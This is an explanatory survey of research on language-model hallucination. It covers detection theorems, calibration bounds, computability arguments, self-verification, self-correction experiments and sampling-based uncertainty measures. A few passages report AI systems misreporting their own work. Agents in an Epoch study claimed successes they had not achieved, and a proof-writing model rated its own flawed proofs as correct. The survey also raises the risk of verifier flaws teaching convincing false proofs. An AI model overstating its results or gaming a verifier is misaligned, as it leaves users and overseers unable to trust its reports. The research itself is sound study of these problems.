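The detector returns "hallucinates" once it has received a statement labeled "false" that the model would produce. If the equation has exactly three solutions, the label on statement 4 is enough. If the model has any false output, that output appears at some finite step, and the detector's answer is correct from then on. If the model has none, the detector never returns "hallucinates".

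The theorem puts no limit on how long detection takes or how many labels it needs. If the model's first false output is the billionth statement shown, the detector will be wrong 999,999,999 times before it is right. The method also recognizes only falsehoods that somebody has already labelled. Practical detectors, such as classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, must generalize from a limited number of labels to new statements, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they can.

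Karbasi and colleagues see the result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback, though they leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it can work if some labels are wrong. The proofs support only the narrower conclusion that a detector generally needs some information about what is false. That information can come from expert labels, but it could also come from a document or a proof checker, neither of which is included in the game.

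### Why learning to predict text leads to errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on the error rate of a *base model*, a model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The bound applies even if all the training text is true.

All plausible texts are divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Training texts come from a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The language model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

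The model can also serve as a classifier: call a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The test set for this classifier is half valid texts drawn from p and half errors picked uniformly at random. Its misclassification rate is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues proved that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

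The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for other percentages. δ is a weaker measure that compares the total probability p̂ gives to all the texts above the threshold with the total p gives them. Standard training tends to make δ small, because if the totals differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

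For example, suppose the birthdays of 100 people are equally likely to come up. Each person has 364 wrong birthday statements and two valid texts, the right birthday and "I don't know", which makes 36,400 wrong statements and 200 valid texts in total. By chance, the training data left out 20 of the birthdays. The model gives each of the other 80 the correct probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over every date for the 20 people.

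Each of those guesses has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. So the classifier accepts the 80 birthdays the model has learned and rejects everything else, including the 20 correct birthdays the model hasn't learned. These 20 are a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The table compares this model with one that puts the same 20% of its probability on "I don't know".

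| | Guesses | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 10% | 10% |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| δ | 0% | 20% |
| Lower bound on err | 19.5% | None (below zero) |
| Actual err | 19.9% | 0% |

The inequality holds because each kind of misclassification implies errors in generation. If the classifier accepts an erroneous text, the model produces that text with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice what the text adds to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must still put about as much probability below the threshold as p does. At most |V|/|E| of this probability can be on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

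The classifier in the theorem uses a particular threshold on the model's probabilities and is tested on examples that include random errors, so the theorem does not establish that models are good at judging their own answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows how many birthdays the training data left out. An estimator that dates back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a random sample are about people mentioned only once, the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. Kalai and Vempala (2024) used this estimator in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to prove a lower bound on how often calibrated models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues later extended the bound to models that answer questions and may abstain.

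Their version assumes that the right answers follow no pattern, so that nobody could work out a missing one from the others. Let sr be the share of N training examples that give the only answer to their question, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If sr is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on the error rate is about 7.7% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. The simple rule that the error rate is at least 20% is therefore a good approximation only with a lot of training data. Kalai and colleagues also described a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to sr, so the bound can't be much higher.

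This helps explain why models make more errors on some subjects than on others. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the theorem gives no lower bound, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But most books and articles are also mentioned several times, and models have often invented references to them. Models may store such references poorly, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

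### Saying "I don't know"

The second model in the table makes no errors because it abstains. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, so its δ is 20% and it is a worse predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler example, a program that answers from a calculator and a fixed database and returns "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Kalai and Vempala also warned readers not to take their bound as proof that hallucinations are inevitable. Later training can reduce errors while worsening calibration, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after that stage than before it.

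Abstaining also loses some right answers. Kalai and colleagues tested this on 4,326 factual questions by having each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This is worthwhile for most purposes, but it lowers the model's score on any test that counts only right answers, because there even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is better than "I don't know".

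If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a right one earns one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 75%, the penalty is three points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

### Arguments from computability

Several papers argue that no language model can avoid hallucination. Some repeat a diagonal argument, including *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), which attributes it to a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli.

 

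The argument starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all questions. The "right" answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the right answer to question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model is wrong infinitely often.

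The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong. Real facts, such as the capital of Australia, don't depend on what any model writes. The theorem rules out a model that would be right whatever the truth happened to be, but nobody needs a model that general. It also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the defined answer is something else.

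*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. A model that must always answer "stops" or "runs forever" will therefore make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a table of corrections could fix them all, and the model and table together would answer correctly in every case, which Turing proved impossible.

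Many individual cases are still easy, and some answers come with evidence. If a model claims that a program stops after 5,000 steps, a verifier can run the program for 5,000 steps to check the claim. Turing's theorem rules out a procedure that settles every case, but it allows a sound verifier that leaves some cases undecided.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examined how much of the problem remains when a system may abstain. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every sentence that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every sentence that the theory can refute, whatever the program does with the rest. A system that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that the theory settles. A program that searches for proofs could answer every question the theory settles, but it would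 run forever on the others. The limit does not apply to simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can settle every question. Imamura describes the theorem as a worst-case result that gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. For example, a model that is wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only six errors in the first million questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from infinitely many errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but this doesn't follow.

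*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction who compete to shape the answer. It proves that when the parts contest the same fact, no way of combining them can report their knowledge truthfully, add no unsupported confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. "Hallucination" here means the unsupported confidence, which can accompany a true answer. In the version of the theorem for transformers, the design behind most language models, the measured excess confidence is always positive and depends on how one divides the model into parts, so it can't be used to test whether an answer is false. Karpowicz acknowledges this and adds that the results do not prove that every model or every query must fail.

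### How often errors must occur

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies how often errors occur. It builds on a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a game like the one above, except that the algorithm has to produce new true statements instead of judging a model. The theorem shows that for any countable collection of infinite worlds, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Generation can therefore succeed where detection fails, because the algorithm can leave out many true statements. In the example with odd and even numbers, it can produce unseen odd numbers forever and always be right, without finding out whether the true even numbers come to an end.

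Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many errors and measure the long-run share of steps with errors. They proved that for some collections of worlds, no algorithm can guarantee only finitely many errors, but some algorithm can guarantee an error rate of zero, as in the example of errors on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They also proved that for any rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection for which an algorithm can guarantee that rate but none can guarantee a lower one. For another collection, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a true statement.

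All these collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could include every world in them. This excludes any collection in which each world has a finite description, but facts without a pattern can produce an uncountable collection. For example, if each person on an endless list could have any of 365 birthdays, the possible worlds are uncountable. The algorithm also has to produce a statement at every step, so it can't abstain. Because of these assumptions, the theorems don't give an error rate for any actual model.

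An algorithm's error rate depends on whether one counts repeated statements. An algorithm that repeats one true statement 99 times for every new false one is wrong on only 1% of steps, but after 1,000 steps it has produced ten different false statements and one true one. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also studied algorithms that are not allowed to repeat a statement, and found the same range of unavoidable error rates.

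## Asking a model to judge its own answer

None of these theorems establishes how well an actual model can recognize its own mistakes, so researchers have had to measure it. The simplest self-check is to ask the model:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The software puts the question and the answer into a new prompt and asks the same model for a verdict. This can be "yes" or "no", a score, or a written critique.
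3. Depending on the verdict, the software accepts the answer, withholds it, or asks the model for a revised one, which can go through step 2 again.

The verdict can also be a probability. The software can ask the model how confident it is and use the number it writes, called its *stated confidence*. To get *P(True)*, the software instead asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the token "True". In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) contrast P(True) with P(IK), short for "I know", which predicts whether the model can answer a question it hasn't yet tried. Both terms come from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues.

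If a model gives the probability that its answer is correct, a designer can set the threshold for accepting the answer according to how serious errors would be, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. This works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

*LLM Self-Check*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a working self-check. The "output rail", a check on text leaving the model, inserts the model's reply into a prompt that asks whether it is "illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person". If the model answers "yes", the software blocks the reply and shows the user a refusal. A longer version of the prompt lists conditions, such as that the reply must be polite and contain no personal information, but it takes more tokens and time. NVIDIA offers these prompts only as starting points and warns that the rail depends heavily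 on how well the model follows them. Designers can also send the prompt to a different model, which makes it an external check.

A *reasoning model*, which writes out its working before it answers, may reach its token limit (1,024 by default) before it answers "yes" or "no", leaving the verdict empty. The input and output rails then treat the text as unsafe and block it. A separate rail for checking facts returns a score of 0.0, because its scoring rule would otherwise accept an empty verdict. PostgreSQL, by contrast, accepts a row whose test result is unknown. Blocking will cause some false rejects, but these are usually less serious than letting a harmful reply through.

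### When judging is easier than answering

A self-check can catch an error only if the model can recognize as wrong something it has just produced. This is plausible if judging is easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that people use the term "generation-verification gap" for several different things:

- A *computational* gap exists when a solution takes a long search to find but little work to confirm, as with the factors of 8,051.
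- A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list. A model that judges an answer only has to choose between "yes" and "no", while a model that produces one has to get every token right.
- An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between appreciating good prose and writing it. It is the hardest to measure because people disagree about what is good.

Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap, since facts have definite answers and researchers can control how often a model sees them in training. Their measure of generation, U_G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. Their measure of verification depends on α, the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

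U_V = (1 − α) · P(accept a right answer) + α · P(reject a wrong answer)

A verifier that always gives the more common verdict scores max(α, 1 − α) without examining any answers. Subtracting this baseline from a verifier's score gives the useful part, U′_V.

For example, they asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4, set to low reasoning, for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If half the proposed scores are wrong, U_V is 0.84 and U′_V is 0.34, so the model is much better than guessing. But if only a tenth are wrong, its U_V is about 0.81, while a verifier that accepts every score has a U_V of 0.9.

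Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these scores and Alice is right. The model accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%. It accepts only Bob's with probability 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. It accepts both about 10% of the time and neither about 18% of the time. Asking the model to judge each answer is far more useful to them than asking it for the score directly, which would be like tossing a coin.

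In a self-check, the proposed answers are the model's own, so α is its error rate, here 50%. If the same acceptance rates applied, a self-check on 100 answers would accept 40 of the 50 right ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones. The share of right answers would rise from 50% to 87% among those accepted, but ten right answers would be withheld. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers made up the wrong scores in their test, while a model has already given its own wrong answers a fairly high probability. A model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" more easily than "The capital of France is London", and its own mistakes are likely to be more like London.

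### How training creates the factual gap

To find out where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues invented facts that models could not have seen before, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and trained models on them. They then asked the models what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether some other substance does. The training data contained no questions of these kinds. The researchers tested four families of open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes each, from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

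Every model tested learned to verify facts before it learned to generate them. At some stages of training, a model could verify facts well above chance but almost never produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. Developers could not have detected the gap from the training loss, the usual measure of progress, because it fell steadily throughout.

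After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. A self-check could therefore be most useful for facts that a model has partly forgotten.

The result for facts that change is less encouraging. The researchers changed every training sentence to name a different substance as the cure for the disease. The models soon gave the new answer when asked for the cure. But when asked to verify answers, they confirmed both the new one and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The new training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Karbasi and colleagues identified a similar difficulty, that true examples alone don't show which statements are false. Real training data probably has the same weakness, because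 news reports usually announce a new champion or prime minister without listing everyone who no longer holds the title.

These small models learned short, clear sentences after their main training, so larger models might have shown a different pattern. To check, the researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, both since replaced by newer models, about events from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered share prices, which many web pages record; basketball scores, which fewer record; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly any record. The models could neither produce nor verify answers about the most obscure events. They could verify but not reliably produce answers about better-known events, and they could do both for the best known. They could do both further back in time for subjects with more coverage, but could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

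The researchers also found traces of the multi-verse state when they asked models whether a song held a certain place in the American singles chart in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

Telling the models to reason for longer made little difference to overall accuracy, but it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept proposed answers, both right and wrong. Smaller versions of the models had wider gaps and tended to lose more of their ability to reject wrong answers than of their ability to accept right ones. The smallest GPT 5.4 model declined to answer most questions about the less-covered subjects, which is sensible given how rarely it was right, but it still agreed to verify answers to them.

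### Whether revision helps

Many early papers reported that a model could improve its answers by criticizing and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the best-known gains depended on information a user would not have. In those experiments, the researchers compared the model's answer with the correct one after each round and stopped if it matched, so revision could turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse.

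"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" shows how much knowing which answers are wrong helps by replacing the model's self-correction with random guessing. GPT-3.5 initially got 75.8% of the questions right on a five-option test of common sense. Replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the other four options fixes a quarter of the errors on average, which raises accuracy to 81.9%. Guessing again among the last three raises it to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by criticizing itself. After four rounds, guessing gets every question right.

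When they removed the correct answers and had the models review and revise every time, accuracy fell or stayed the same:

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

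The prompt probably caused the large drop in scores on the common sense test. Asking a model to find problems with its answer suggests that there are some, and the wrong options on this test often look relevant, so GPT-3.5 switched to one of them.

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how many of the first answers are right. If a is the share of first answers that are right, u is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy rises only if (1 − a)u is greater than ad. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in mathematics, so it had to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones just to keep accuracy the same. A model that starts at 50% improves if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones.

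Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions a program can easily check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks, and "Mystery" Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its words disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it rejected the solution, up to 15 times. They compared this self-checking with a sound external verifier, which accepted only correct solutions and otherwise told GPT-4 only that its solution was wrong.

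| | Solved with one answer | With self-critique | With a sound verifier | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

Self-critique did worst in graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and kept trying until it ran out of attempts. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but 76% of the solutions were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have been more accurate. Its written critiques also mentioned connections that did not exist in the graph. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected relatively few correct solutions.

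The external verifier helped almost entirely through its verdicts, and more detailed feedback made little difference except in Blocksworld. GPT-4 did about as well overall when the researchers gave it no feedback and asked the same question up to 15 times, until the verifier accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues argue that there is no particular reason to expect checking an answer to be easier for a language model than producing one, because the model does not carry out the algorithm that makes checking easy for a program.

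GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and newer models do much better on at least some of these tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer and then revise without outside feedback. One task was SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a logical formula. Like graph colouring, it can take a long search to solve but is easy to check. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The columns for right answers lost come from the paper's rates of answers changed from right to wrong.

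| | SAT accuracy, before → after | Right SAT answers lost | HLE accuracy, before → after | Right HLE answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 10% → 13% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 11% → 14% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 1% | 14% → 20% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 1% | 17% → 24% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 27% |

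(Gemini Pro is version 3 for SAT and version 2.5 for HLE.)

On SAT, revision corrected many wrong answers and made almost no right ones wrong, so the models evidently could tell the two apart. On HLE, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers, but accuracy still rose because there were so many wrong answers to correct. Claude Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones. Switching answers at random would also correct some wrong ones, so the rise in HLE scores is poor evidence that these models recognize their mistakes. For three of the five models, the rise was not statistically significant.

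Stav and colleagues also found that, on a collection of difficult reasoning problems called BBEH, revision tended to help more on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on those that required more reasoning (0.54). Revision did little or no good on film recommendations, which were neither easy to verify nor heavy on reasoning. These correlations are approximate because language models rated how verifiable the subtasks were.

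In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, revising its clues lowered Claude Haiku's score from 0.99 to 0.89. The model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, so it was hardly judging the first clue. A very high revision rate is a useful warning sign because designers can measure it without knowing the right answers.

The method of revision also matters. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on seven tests. Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 19% to 41%. The starting score was below the 25% or so expected from guessing, since GPQA questions normally have four options, which suggests that something was wrong with the first prompt. Huang and colleagues had already warned that revision can appear to work because it makes up for a poor initial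 instruction. Another method, Reflexion without external tools, lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by 16 points. DeepSeek-V3, which already had some checking built into its training, gained little from any of the methods.

A model that correctly rejects its own answer may still fail to find a better one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, a second model that had seen the solution explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the best models remained 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to use clear and accurate feedback, and the researchers could not explain this failure by overconfidence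 or unfamiliar subject matter. When errors have serious consequences, it may be safer to withhold an answer that the model rejects than to ask for a revision and accept the result.

### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it does not use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the software starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not the same sentence in its own reply has the knowledge but does not use it.

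Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot", one minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that succeeds 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models not trained to reason at length was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic to faulty steps in longer solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41%.

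Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. The likely reason is that ordinary chat models learn to imitate example answers that are mostly polished. More than half of these answers contain no word like "wait" or "however", while training examples written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. When Tsui trained a model on only 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76%.

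These errors came from elsewhere, though, so the model would not have made many of them itself. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the rest, and neither moving the text nor adding "Wait" will help with those.

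Still, moving the text takes almost no effort. NVIDIA's output rail already does this by putting the reply into a new prompt instead of asking the model to continue. Asking for an answer and a verdict in the same reply will probably work less well.

### Training a model to check itself

Training a model to give better answers does not necessarily make it a better judge of them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems in two ways: the usual way, which rewards right answers, and a second way that rewarded only correct verdicts on the model's own answers. For the second, the model produced eight answers to each problem, and a rule-based matcher labelled each one right or wrong. They dropped problems on which every answer was wrong, and chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers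 so that the model could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

| Accuracy (%) | Solving, trained to answer | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

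Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. They also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think a model that is better at noticing when its work is wrong does less pointless rechecking.

The paper concludes that learning to answer does not improve judging, but its results support this mainly for the smaller models. The largest model gained 4.4 points in judging from learning to answer, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge. The judging scores in the table are also for solutions written by a different model, so they measure general skill at checking mathematics more than a model's ability to catch its own errors.

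Rule-based labels are available only when each problem has a short final answer. A mathematical proof has no such answer, and a correct final result can follow from faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Experts scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor gaps and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then rewarded the model for giving scores close to the experts' scores.

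A verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while reporting a flaw that wasn't there. A second checker, the "meta-verifier", was therefore trained to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. When its judgments were included in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

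They next trained a model to write proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it produce both and rewarded each:

R = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy part is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the score that the model gives its own proof and s is the verifier's score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for the written assessment. If that mark is 1, the rewards are:

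| | Model scores its proof 1 | Model scores its proof 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier scores the proof 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Verifier scores the proof 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof, and a higher one still for fixing the flaw first. But the largest part of the reward still depends on how the verifier scores the proof, so mistakes in the verifier could teach the model to write convincing but false proofs. To help the verifier keep catching the model's mistakes, the researchers retrained it on new proofs that were hard to check. Experts labelled these proofs at first. Later, the researchers labelled them automatically by running the verifier many times and using the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it found.

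The finished model both wrote and checked proofs. For competition problems, it began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, it had a proof that passed all 64 checks. For the others, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is strong evidence that self-checks can work on difficult mathematics when a model has been trained extensively to check proofs, with much of that training based on experts' labels, and can check each proof many times.

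Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. To find the right choice, the researchers had the model try each question five times. In mathematics, they counted the model as able to solve a question if at least one attempt was right. Without this training, models tended to attempt questions they could not solve.

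Training with a reward for the right choice worked best. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both choices count equally, Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80. That is slightly above the 0.78 from measuring agreement among five full answers, which takes much more computation. The models also kept their ability to solve problems. Training them to imitate the correct labels instead left them with an average of about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. The labels also no longer described these models, because they had mostly lost the ability to answer.

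A model can be right about its overall success rate and still be poor at judging which individual questions it can solve. After one kind of imitation training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and was able to solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a question were correct, a lower share than if it had attempted every question.

### Judging work that has no right answer

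Much professional work, unlike proofs and puzzles, has no right answer. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026, the best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A follow-up that included newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of the six tested met the standard for employees.

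A model that checks its own open-ended work may favour it, because it probably judges by the same standards it used to write. If those standards reward a long list of findings, the model may write one and then give a lower score to a person's answer that includes only the two that matter. This could happen even if the model cannot tell which work is its own. It does not always happen, since Davidson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models preferred stronger models' output to their own. Before asking a model to choose between its own draft and a person's, a designer should therefore test it on pairs where people have already agreed which is better.

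Long projects add a difficulty, because the user may see little more than the model's account of what it achieved. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch could measure how much each method improved a model, so it did not have to rely on the agents' claims.

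## Signs of uncertainty in repeated answers and internal activations

A model's own account of its work can be unreliable, but software can also look for signs of uncertainty that are missing from that account. Some of these self-checks repeat the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. Others examine the model's activations as it answers. Each method works only if what it measures differs between right and wrong answers.

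### Comparing repeated answers

Repeated answers differ because the software picks tokens at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the answers hardly vary, so sampling methods use a higher one.

The simplest method is *majority voting*:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Extract the final answer from each output and group the ones that match.
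3. Return the most common answer, with its share of the votes as a rough measure of confidence.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and answers 1937 six times, 1936 three times and 1933 once. Voting returns 1937, the correct year, with 60% of the votes. But taking more samples makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. For a question with two possible answers, a vote among 11 samples is right 75% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

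Voting requires short answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for a biography. In 2023, Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT for longer text. The model writes the answer to be checked, then several more answers to the same prompt. The software compares each sentence of the original with every extra answer. In one version, a language model checks whether the extra answer supports the sentence, and the software records 0 for yes and 1 for no. The sentence's score is the average, so a sentence supported by only two of ten extra answers scores 0.8.

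*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i, which the software can estimate from the model's token probabilities or from the share of answers in the group. For the ten answers about the bridge, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

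The software groups the answers by testing for mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. "It opened in 1937" and "1937 was the year it opened" entail each other, so they go in the same group. This test recognizes paraphrases that many rule-based matchers miss, but judging entailment usually requires a language model, and grouping errors change the entropy. The test is also strict. "It opened in May 1937" entails "It opened in 1937" but not the reverse, so the two count as different meanings even though they agree about the year.

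### When every answer is wrong in the same way

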